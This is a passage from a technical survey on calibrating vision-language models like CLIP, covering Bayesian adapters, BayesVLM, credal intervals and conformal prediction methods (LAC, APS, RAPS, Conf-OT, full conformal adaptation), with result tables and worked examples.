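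With MaPLe, this raised accuracy from 82.03% to 83.28% on base classes and from 75.03% to 76.08% on new classes. Without the repulsion, new-class accuracy was 75.47%, so keeping the solutions apart accounts for more than half of the new-class gain. With the newer method MMRL, new-class accuracy rose from 76.52% to 77.44%, and about 60% of that increase came from EuroSAT. Bendou and colleagues compare only accuracy, but their set-up would suit a calibration test well because each ensemble could be compared with its own members.

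Their results table lists APP's ResNet-50 accuracies beside figures for ViT-B/16, which can mislead readers into thinking APP is eight points worse than zero-shot CLIP on new classes.

### A Bayesian adapter

*BayesAdapter* (Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2024) did measure calibration, on the classes used for training. It builds on CLAP, a linear classifier whose weight vectors $w_c$ start at the text embeddings $t_c$. CLAP adds a penalty $\lambda_c\lVert w_c - t_c\rVert^2$ to the cross-entropy loss. Minimizing the total gives the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on the text embeddings. BayesAdapter keeps the same centre but learns a normal distribution for each weight vector, using a bound of the same form as in Bayesian prompt learning. It then averages the predicted probabilities over draws from these distributions.

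The table gives percentages for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over the 11 datasets and over training sets of 1 to 32 images per class. CrossModal is a linear classifier that also uses the class names as training examples. The last two columns show the share of test images with confidence above 90% and above 99%. For all four methods, accuracy on those images was at least as high as the threshold.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Above 90% | Above 99% |
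|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 76.98 | 5.35 | 39.6 | 12.5 |
| TaskRes | 76.85 | 4.48 | 41.5 | 14.9 |
| CrossModal | 75.88 | 3.89 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| BayesAdapter | 76.42 | 3.84 | 49.1 | 21.9 |

BayesAdapter is clearly better calibrated than CLAP but practically equal to CrossModal. With ResNet-50, its lead over CrossModal is larger, with an ECE of 4.15% for BayesAdapter, 4.61% for CrossModal and 6.59% for CLAP. TIP-Adapter was again poorly calibrated with ViT-B/16, where its fine-tuned version had an ECE of 29.38%, compared with 5.87% with ResNet-50.

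Reliability diagrams for ResNet-50 show that CLAP, TaskRes and CrossModal are underconfident. BayesAdapter improves on them by being more confident, which is the opposite of what averaging should do. The size of the expected effect is easy to estimate. If a logit gap is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, its averaged two-class probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m'}}, \qquad m' = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}$$

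The prior has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. At a logit scale of 100, this gives each logit a standard deviation of 1 and the gap between two logits a variance of 2. Averaging the predictions over this distribution would then lower the confidence from 0.88 to 0.82 when the mean gap is 2.

BayesAdapter's average weights must therefore produce wider gaps than CLAP's. Two possible reasons are that BayesAdapter replaces CLAP's class-specific penalty weights with a single prior width, and that it phases in the pull toward the prior during training. Training CLAP with the same prior width and schedule would show whether the distribution over weights contributes anything.

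The share of high-confidence images also needs careful interpretation, because an underconfident model makes few predictions above 99% even if it ranks right answers above wrong ones perfectly. On EuroSAT with four images per class, CLAP had no predictions above 99%, while BayesAdapter had 10.5%. A temperature below 1 would raise CLAP's confidence, and therefore its share.

Morales-Álvarez and colleagues tried SaLS, which restores the zero-shot logit range, but not a fitted temperature. With ResNet-50, SaLS raised CLAP's ECE from 6.59% to 10.33% and TaskRes's from 5.73% to 10.45%. These results support the earlier concern that SaLS causes underconfidence on the task used for training.

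BayesAdapter needs few Monte Carlo samples per training step. Its ECE stayed between 4.13% and 4.17% as the number of samples varied from one to ten. The prior's width mattered more for accuracy. Reducing the prior's standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 58.7%.

The experiments did not include new classes, but the formulas imply that the weights for a class with no images would follow the prior, which is the original text embedding plus noise. Predictions among new classes would therefore match those of zero-shot CLIP, but with slightly lower confidence, about 0.66 instead of 0.71 in the running example. This would avoid CoOp's overconfidence but offer little advantage over using zero-shot CLIP for those classes.

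### BayesVLM: from uncertain weights to softer probabilities

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li et al., 2024) presents BayesVLM, which estimates the uncertainty in a model's last layers without changing its weights. In CLIP, these layers are a matrix $P$ that projects the image encoder's features $\phi$ into the shared space and a second matrix that does the same for text. BayesVLM treats both matrices as uncertain and the rest of the model as fixed.

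The estimate uses a Laplace approximation, which is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the sum of the loss's curvature and a term from the prior. The variance is small where the data determine the weights well, meaning that a small change in the weights would sharply raise the pre-training loss. Baumann and colleagues estimate the curvature from 327,000 image-text pairs.

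The uncertainty then passes through three steps. First, the projected embedding $g = P\phi$ is normally distributed, because it is a linear function of $P$:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(P_0\phi,\; (\phi^\top \tilde A^{-1}\phi)\,\tilde B^{-1}\bigr)$$

$P_0$ is the trained matrix, $\tilde A$ summarizes the features in the pre-training sample, and $\tilde B$ summarizes how the loss responds to the embedding. The variance is large when $\phi$ points in a direction that was rare in pre-training. The same holds for text, so an unusual class name gets a more uncertain embedding. The priors on prompts described above cannot adjust uncertainty in this way, because they contain no information about class names.

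The second step turns uncertain embeddings into uncertain similarities. If the image embedding has means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, and the text embedding has means $\nu_i$ and variances $\rho_i^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\nu_i}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad \text{Var}[\cos] \approx \frac{\sum_i \bigl(\sigma_i^2(\nu_i^2 + \rho_i^2) + \rho_i^2\mu_i^2\bigr)}{D}$$

with $D = \sum_i(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2)\,\sum_i(\nu_i^2 + \rho_i^2)$. Uncertainty makes the expected squared lengths in $D$ larger without changing the sum of products, so the expected similarity shrinks. The third step divides each expected logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi s_k^2/8}$, where $s_k^2$ is that logit's variance, and applies the softmax.

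In the running example, suppose the text embeddings are certain and uncertainty in the image embedding adds 10% to its expected squared length, spread evenly over 512 dimensions. The similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.27 shrink to 0.286, 0.277 and 0.257. Each has a standard deviation of 0.013, or 1.3 logits, so the last step divides the logits by 1.30. Confidence falls from 0.71 to 0.63.

These formulas do not account for how an error in the image embedding moves the similarities of related classes together. Much of that shared error would cancel in the differences between logits, so exact averaging would lower confidence less than the formulas do. A multiplier on the curvature sets the overall amount of uncertainty, and Baumann and colleagues chose it to minimize log loss on labelled ImageNet images. They fitted their temperature-scaling baseline on the same images with the same criterion.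 Unlike a single temperature, BayesVLM's correction varies with the image and the class name.

The next table averages their results for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 on seven datasets. Test-time augmentation combines predictions over altered copies of each image.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.0 | 6.24 | 1.09 |
| Temperature fitted on ImageNet | 74.0 | 3.75 | 1.02 |
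| Test-time augmentation | 73.5 | 6.52 | 1.10 |
| BayesVLM | 74.2 | 2.28 | 1.02 |

BayesVLM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all seven datasets, though the difference on UCF101 was only 0.04 points. Log loss was the same for both, so one fitted temperature would do as well for a user who cares about that measure. Log loss also depends on how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, so varying the correction seems to have matched confidence to accuracy better without making the probabilities more informative overall.

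BayesVLM adds less than 5% to running time and needs no sampling. When the pre-training data are unavailable, the curvature can be estimated from a different web collection, which gave an average ECE of 2.30%. Its second step is also useful alone for models that already output uncertain embeddings. On one such model, PCME++, it cut average ECE from 12.5% to 6.7% with almost the same accuracy.

Neither correction used labels from the seven datasets, so the gains carry over to new tasks, but only for a model without fine-tuning. Baumann and colleagues also fine-tuned the projection layers on images chosen for their uncertainty, but for that experiment they report accuracy and log loss, not ECE. Applying BayesVLM to a CoOp prompt would be a useful test and take little compute. If the learned context vectors cause the text encoder to produce features with unusual directions for new class names,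 the method should lower confidence on those names.

### Probability intervals instead of one average

An average doesn't show how much the plausible models disagree. Two prompts that both give a probability of 0.7 have the same average as two that give 0.9 and 0.5. A credal prediction instead keeps a set of plausible probabilities. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) constructs an interval of plausible probabilities for each class from a single trained model, and demonstrates the method on CLIP.

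Their method adds a number $t$ to the logit of class $k$ for every image and checks how well the shifted model still fits the $n$ training labels. It accepts all shifts that satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\log p_{y_i}(t) - \log p_{y_i}(0)\bigr] \;\ge\; \log \alpha$$

so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the likelihood of the labels must stay at or above half its original value. The smallest and largest accepted shifts give the lower and upper ends of the interval. If shifts between −0.5 and 0.5 are acceptable for the first class in the running example, its probability of 0.71 becomes an interval from 0.59 to 0.80. A smaller $\alpha$ gives wider intervals. The search needs only logits, so it avoids training an ensemble.

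ECE does not apply directly to intervals. Hofman and colleagues measure how narrow the intervals are and how often they contain the true class probabilities. The second measure requires an estimate of those probabilities, for example from many people's labels for the same image.

The method is of little use for new classes if all the labelled images belong to base classes. Lowering the logit of a class absent from the labels can only improve the fit, so every negative shift is acceptable and the interval starts at zero. Its upper end depends on how much probability the model assigns to that class on base-class images. So a new-class prediction with a confidence of 0.9 would get an interval from 0 to at least 0.9, whether or not the model is overconfident.

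## Conformal prediction: label sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives each image a prediction set of candidate labels instead of a single confidence score. The user picks an error rate, such as 10%, and the method makes the sets large enough that coverage, the share of images whose set contains the true label, is at least 90% on average. The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, as long as the user has labelled images from the same source as the test images. Adapting CLIP can break that condition, and new classes without labelled images always break it.

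### Split conformal prediction step by step

Suppose a user accepts a 10% error rate and has 99 labelled images that the model did not train on. Split conformal prediction, the most common version, takes three steps.

1. Score each labelled image by one minus the probability that the model gives its true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a test image, calculate the same score for every candidate label, and include each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

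If the threshold is 0.88, a label needs a probability of at least 0.12. In the running example, the three classes have probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the set contains the first two. For $n$ labelled images and an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for image $X$ and $Y$ is its true label.

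The proof depends only on ranks. The score of the test image's true label and the scores of the 99 labelled images make 100 scores in total. If the test image comes from the same source as the labelled images, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). The true label enters the set when that rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90%. This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If the model is often confident in wrong answers, many labelled images give their true label a low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Even a useless model reaches 90% coverage, but its sets contain most of the labels.

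The formal condition is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. Independent random draws from one collection satisfy this condition, but calibrating on photographs and testing on drawings violates it.

The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 images per set, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky user might get 85%.

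The coverage guarantee is also an average over classes. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026), in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, measured coverage separately for each class, using zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 and 1,000 calibration images per dataset. On Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft, coverage was practically zero for the worst-covered class, and high coverage of other classes offset this in the average.

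### LAC, APS and RAPS

The example uses the LAC (least ambiguous classifier) score, which tends to give the smallest sets but applies the same probability cutoff to every image. If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over ten labels, none reaches the cutoff of 0.12, so the set is empty even though the model is very unsure about the image.

APS (adaptive prediction sets) instead adds up the probabilities of all labels that rank above the candidate:

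$$S_{\text{APS}}(x, y) = \sum_{j:\, p_j > p_y} p_j + u\,p_y$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that makes coverage exact. With $u = 0.5$, the ten near-equal labels have scores of about 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, and nine of them fall below a threshold of 0.88. APS therefore gives longer sets when the model is less certain.

Its weakness is the long tail of unlikely labels. On ImageNet, hundreds of them can fit under the threshold. RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty that grows with the label's rank $o$:

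$$S_{\text{RAPS}}(x, y) = S_{\text{APS}}(x, y) + \lambda \max(0,\, o - k)$$

With the common settings $\lambda = 0.001$ and $k = 1$, the label in 101st place has 0.1 added to its score.

Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, compared the three scores on 15 datasets with zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16. APS and RAPS produced larger sets than LAC but covered the classes somewhat more evenly. At 90% coverage, the average set had 5.5 labels with LAC, 9.9 with APS and 8.1 with RAPS. The class coverage gap (the average absolute difference between a class's coverage and the target) was 10.4 points with LAC, 8.4 with APS and 8.5 with RAPS.

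Chance inflates this gap when each class has few test images, much as it inflates ECE. For LAC, the gap was 9.7 points with 90% of the images in the test set and 11.7 points with 20%.

Comparisons between scores can also mislead if their overall coverage differs. On OxfordPets, Fuchs and colleagues found that coverage for the worst-covered breed was 11% with LAC and 90% with APS. But with APS, class coverage differed from the 90% target by eight points on average. If no class was below 90%, average coverage must have been about 98%, so part of the improvement came from sets that were larger than the target required.

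### Why the same images cannot serve for adaptation and calibration

Using the same few labelled images per class both to adapt CLIP and to set the threshold breaks exchangeability, because the adapted model was trained on the labels of the calibration images but not those of the test images. Suppose the adapted model gives the true label a probability above 0.95 for at least 95% of its training images. The threshold is then below 0.05, and a test label needs a probability above 0.95 to enter the set. The model gives lower probabilities to the true labels of images it wasn't trained on, so the sets omit many of those labels.

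In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues tested adapted models on nine medical datasets. Adaptation raised accuracy by 16.9 points and made the label sets smaller, but coverage fell below the target when the same images were used for both adaptation and conformal calibration.

The simplest solution is to adapt on half the labelled images and calibrate on the other half. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) tried this on 11 standard datasets with an average of 16 labelled images per class. The average set shrank from 4.8 labels for zero-shot CLIP to 2.2, and coverage was 90.7%. The smaller calibration set made coverage vary about 20% more between random draws of the labelled images. With four labelled images per class, coverage varied by about 4.5 percentage points in either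 direction.

### Conf-OT: adjusting calibration and test images together

Conf-OT, the method in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, avoids splitting the labelled images by adapting without training on their labels. It puts the logits of all $N$ calibration images and $M$ test images into one matrix and looks for a new matrix $Q$ of class assignments:

$$\max_Q \sum_{k,i} Q_{ki}\, z_{ki} + \varepsilon H(Q), \qquad \sum_i Q_{ki} = m_k, \quad \sum_k Q_{ki} = \frac{1}{N+M}$$

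The first term favours assignments that agree with CLIP's logits, and the entropy $H(Q)$ keeps them from putting all of an image's weight on one class. The constraints give every image the same total weight and give class $k$ a total weight of $m_k$, its frequency among the calibration labels. Conf-OT approximately solves this optimal transport problem by alternately rescaling the rows and columns three times. Ordinary split conformal prediction then uses the new probabilities.

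For example, suppose 10% of the calibration images show cats and 90% show dogs, but CLIP gives cats 20% of the total probability. Rescaling the rows halves every cat probability and multiplies every dog probability by 1.125. If an image's probabilities were 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, they become 0.3 and 0.45. Rescaling the column then gives 0.4 and 0.6, so the prediction changes from cat to dog.

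With ResNet-50 and LAC at 90% coverage, Conf-OT reduced the average set from 10.8 to 8.6 labels. With ViT-B/16, the reduction was from 5.5 to 4.4, and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. About 40% of the ResNet-50 reduction came from ImageNet-Sketch, where the average set fell from 40.7 to 27.4 labels. On ImageNet it fell only from 5.2 to 4.8. (These tests used calibration images from each dataset, so the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch were not a distribution shift.)

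Most of the benefit of Conf-OT comes from knowing the class frequencies. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues gave all classes equal weight, the average ViT-B/16 set with LAC had 5.3 labels, barely fewer than the 5.5 without Conf-OT. Conf-OT is therefore likely to help less when the test images have a different class mix from the calibration images, and coverage may drop.

The method takes the class frequencies from the calibration labels alone, so it doesn't treat calibration and test images in exactly the same way, and the rank argument no longer strictly applies. The effect seems small in practice. Average coverage stayed between 89.8% and 90.2%, even with only a tenth of the images for calibration or with test batches of eight.

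Other methods that adapt on unlabelled test images did worse. With ResNet-50 and LAC, TransCLIP, which groups images by similarity, had smaller sets than Conf-OT (7.8 labels) but covered only 86% of images. At a 95% target, it covered 88%. The shortfall varied with the score and the encoder. TransCLIP kept 90% coverage with RAPS and reached 89% with ViT-B/16 and LAC. It also took about 12 seconds per dataset on a GPU, while Conf-OT took 0.6 seconds without one.

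### Full conformal adaptation

Full conformal prediction uses every labelled image for both training and calibration and still keeps the guarantee. It does so by giving the test image the same treatment as the labelled ones. For each candidate label, the method

1. adds the test image to the labelled images, with the candidate as its label,
2. trains the classifier on this enlarged set,
3. scores every image with the new classifier, and
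4. keeps the candidate if the test image's score is no higher than the threshold from the labelled images.

One of the candidates is the true label, and for that candidate the classifier has trained on the test image with its correct label, just as it has on the other images. The test score is therefore again equally likely to have any rank. This requires that the training not depend on the order of the images.

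Training on a wrong candidate label also teaches the classifier to associate the image with that label, which can make the label sets larger. The larger problem is computation, because each test image requires one training run per candidate label. Retraining CLIP itself this often would be infeasible, so *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* trains only a linear classifier on top of frozen embeddings.

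Even that is slow with ordinary gradient descent. On a dataset of 30,000 skin-tissue images with 16 classes, it would take 2.8 seconds per image, or about 23 hours in total. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues therefore use an approximate solution called SS-Text, which drops the part of the loss that pushes images away from wrong classes. The remaining part has an exact minimum:

$$w_c = t_c + \sum_{i \in \text{class } c} v_i$$

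The vector for class $c$ is the sum of its text embedding and the embeddings of its labelled images, so the class name has the same weight as one image. Adding a test image takes one vector addition, and the time per image falls to about 30 milliseconds.

The tests used tissue, retinal and chest X-ray images, three models trained on medical data, and 16 labelled images per class. The label sets were up to 27% smaller than those from split conformal prediction on the zero-shot model, with about the same coverage. With LAC at a 95% target, the class coverage gap fell from 5.7 to 5.0 points, whereas adapting and calibrating naively on the same images raised it to 6.9.

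On individual medical datasets, however, coverage often missed the target, even for the unadapted zero-shot model. The labelled images were balanced across classes, but the test images were not, and they came from different patients. The labelled and test images were therefore not exchangeable before any method was applied, and full conformal adaptation cannot correct this.

### Scaling to a thousand classes

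On ImageNet, which has 1,000 candidate labels, gradient-based full conformal prediction would take about 500 seconds per image. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu reduced the time to 0.03 seconds with two changes.

The larger saving comes from a faster classifier based on linear discriminant analysis. It calculates each class vector as

$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of the class, shifted toward its text embedding, and $\Sigma$ describes how images vary around their class names. One added image changes $\Sigma$ in a simple way, so a standard formula updates the inverse without recomputing it. This alone brings the time down to 0.33 seconds.

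The other change is to discard unlikely labels first. Split conformal prediction with zero-shot CLIP and an error rate of 0.5% produces a long list of candidates. Full conformal prediction with an error rate of 9.5% then tests only those. The true label is missing from the result only if one of the two steps rejects it, so the total error rate is at most 10%.

The table gives averages over the 11 datasets at a 90% target, with ViT-B/16 and an average of 16 labelled images per class.

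| Procedure | Use of labelled images | Coverage (%) | Mean set size | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | All for calibration | 90.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Conf-OT | All for calibration | 90.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Split, with adaptation | Half for each purpose | 90.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Full conformal | All for both purposes | 90.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Full conformal with pruning | All for both purposes | 90.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

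Adapting with labels helps far more than Conf-OT does, and the full conformal methods are only slightly better than splitting the data. With pruning, 68% of sets contain a single label, compared with 64% for the split method, but some uncertain images get larger sets. Coverage was at most half a percentage point below the target in 82% of runs with pruning, 78% with the full method without pruning, and 77% with splitting. Most of the pruned version's advantage in coverage therefore comes from its slightly conservative error budget.

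The formal guarantee covers the pruning but not the fast classifier. The classifier stabilises its matrix inversion with a correction estimated from the labelled images alone, so it treats the test image slightly differently. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu found negligible differences from exact versions. With four labelled images per class, coverage was slightly below the target.

### Does miscalibration from adaptation affect the sets?

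In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) measured label sets for versions of CLIP ViT-B adapted with 16 training images per class. The columns for matching data show averages over 11 datasets, with a separate model adapted to each. For the columns on shifted data, they adapted the models on ImageNet and averaged the results over the ImageNet variants. CLAP is a linear classifier that stays close to the text embeddings.

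| Method | Matching, LAC | Matching, APS | Matching, RAPS | Shifted, LAC | Shifted, APS | Shifted, RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 5.29 | 6.98 | 6.49 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 9.93 |
| CLAP | 2.13 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 7.55 | 17.41 | 9.89 |
| CoOp | 2.07 | 2.87 | 2.47 | 7.86 | 16.35 | 10.03 |
| KgCoOp | 2.10 | 3.11 | 2.53 | 7.54 | 16.68 | 9.79 |

On matching data, all three methods cut the average set size by more than half with LAC. CoOp also reduced the class coverage gap, from 11.4 to 8.3 points with LAC and from 9.4 to 5.9 points with APS. On shifted data, set sizes fell clearly only with APS, and the class coverage gaps hardly changed.

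Higher accuracy is a simpler explanation for the smaller sets than the overconfidence that Fillioux and colleagues link them to. KgCoOp tends to be underconfident on the classes it trained on, while CoOp's confidence there is about right, yet the two methods produce sets of almost the same size. The threshold compensates for a general error in confidence, so set size depends mostly on how highly the model ranks the true label.

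A test of temperature scaling supports this for LAC but not for APS. For a linear ImageNet classifier trained on CLIP's image features, dividing the logits by 1.1 reduced ECE from 2.70% to 1.63%. The average set hardly changed with LAC (3.03 labels before, 3.01 after) and shrank slightly with RAPS, from 3.73 to 3.53. With APS it grew from 9.50 to 11.11. A higher temperature moves probability to the hundreds of unlikely labels, and APS adds up those small amounts when it decides how many labels to include. A user of APS may have to choose between better calibration and smaller sets.

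### Coverage under distribution shift

Fillioux and colleagues also set the threshold on ImageNet and tested on its four variants, where the coverage guarantee no longer holds. APS stayed at or near 90% coverage on all of them by producing much larger sets. LAC and RAPS fell below the target for several combinations of model and test set. On ImageNet-A, most classes had coverage fairly close to 90% with APS, while with RAPS class coverage was spread almost evenly from very low to full.

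Calibration may explain the difference. If a model's probabilities were exactly right for every image, the APS score of the true label would be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of how hard the image was. A threshold of 0.9 would then give 90% coverage on any collection of images. LAC lacks this property because true labels have lower probabilities on harder images, so a fixed cutoff rejects more of them. The penalty on long sets in RAPS also removes the property. Good calibration is therefore useful when the coverage guarantee fails, although the guarantee itself does not require it.

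### Local thresholds and unstable rankings

Two methods from 2026 try to make the sets fit individual images better. Localized conformal prediction, which Fuchs and colleagues adapted to CLIP, gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the test image. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are two image embeddings, the weight is

$$H(f_i, f_j) = \frac{1 + e^{-m(1-\tau)}}{1 + e^{-m(f_i \cdot f_j - \tau)}}$$

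This equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls as the similarity drops, faster for larger $m$. The threshold is a weighted quantile of the calibration scores. The method adjusts the quantile level to preserve average coverage.

With LAC and ViT-B/16, the average set on DTD shrank from 15.8 to 14.6 labels. When the weight was plain cosine similarity, it grew to 17.0 instead. On Food101, sets grew from 1.2 to 1.4 labels even with the new weight. The class coverage gap barely changed on any dataset, so local thresholds did not solve the problem of neglected classes. Fuchs and colleagues also chose $m$ and $\tau$ to minimize set size on the same calibration images that set the threshold. The exact guarantee requires separate images for choosing these values, although tuning two numbers probably does little harm.

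*Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, by Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), addresses labels whose scores change from one version of a model to another. The versions could be adapters trained on differently weighted data, or different wordings of a prompt. Averaging the scores hides this instability, whereas Zeng and colleagues use it to rank the labels. With $M$ versions and $K$ labels, they estimate how often label $i$ is among the top $k$:

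$$V_{k/K}(i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\text{label } i \text{ is in the top } k \text{ in version } m]$$

A label's r-value is the smallest fraction $k/K$ at which this frequency is high enough, and it replaces the usual conformal score. With 100 labels and a required frequency of 80% at every $k$, a label that always comes second has an r-value of 0.02. A label that comes first in half the versions and tenth in the other half has an r-value of 0.10, even if its average score is higher.

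The coverage guarantee still holds because the rank argument works for any score, provided the versions were not trained on the calibration images. The theoretical support for smaller sets is weaker, because the theorem comparing the method with ordinary conformal prediction assumes that r-values are no more likely to admit a false label, which is almost the same as assuming the result. Zeng and colleagues report smaller sets in experiments that include CLIP, mainly where the variation between versions is informative. When the versions agree, the method behaves like ordinary conformal prediction.

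### New classes with no calibration images

A class can be missing from the calibration images by chance or by design. SUN397 has 397 classes, so a random sample of 1,000 images is likely to miss about 30 of them. The average guarantee still holds because it already accounts for random sampling. In the base-to-new protocol, the calibration images all come from base classes and the images of interest all come from new ones. There is no guarantee for the new classes because the two groups are not exchangeable.

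Overconfidence then reduces coverage. When the model's prediction is wrong, the true label's LAC, APS or RAPS score is at least as large as the model's confidence in that prediction. If that confidence is above the threshold, so is the score, and the set misses the true label.

CoOp on pathMNIST's pathology images shows how far coverage could fall. It was right on 92.5% of base-class images, so a 90% target requires only about one label per image. On new classes it was right on 31.6% of images, with an estimated mean confidence of 93%. Most sets for these images would also contain a single label, and coverage would probably be not far above 32%. If half the test images belonged to new classes, overall coverage would be around 61% instead of 90%.

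The more elaborate methods don't solve this:

- Conf-OT gives each class its frequency among the calibration labels. For a new class this is zero, so the formula sets its probability to zero on every image and the sets never contain it. Equal class weights would avoid this but lose most of the method's benefit.
- In full conformal adaptation, the test image would be the only example of a new class. With SS-Text and class vectors rescaled to length one, a name with a similarity of 0.30 to the image would rise to 0.81, and one with 0.20 would rise to 0.77. Nearly every new name would look like a good match, so the sets could become too long to be useful.
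- Localized conformal prediction can find base-class images that look similar, but their scores show how the model handles names it trained on, not new ones.

The experiments with Conf-OT, full conformal adaptation, localized prediction and adapted CLIP models all took calibration and test images from the same classes, so they don't show whether any of these methods keeps its coverage on held-out classes. Zero-shot CLIP is the most promising candidate for keeping coverage there. Its average accuracy and calibration are similar on base and new classes, so a threshold set on one group might roughly suit the other.

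A few labelled images of the new classes would restore the guarantee. At a 10% error rate, nine are enough if they are a random sample of the new-class images the model will classify. The threshold is then the highest of the nine scores. Coverage on new classes averages at least 90%, but it varies between samples with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a user who needs dependable coverage would have to label more images.
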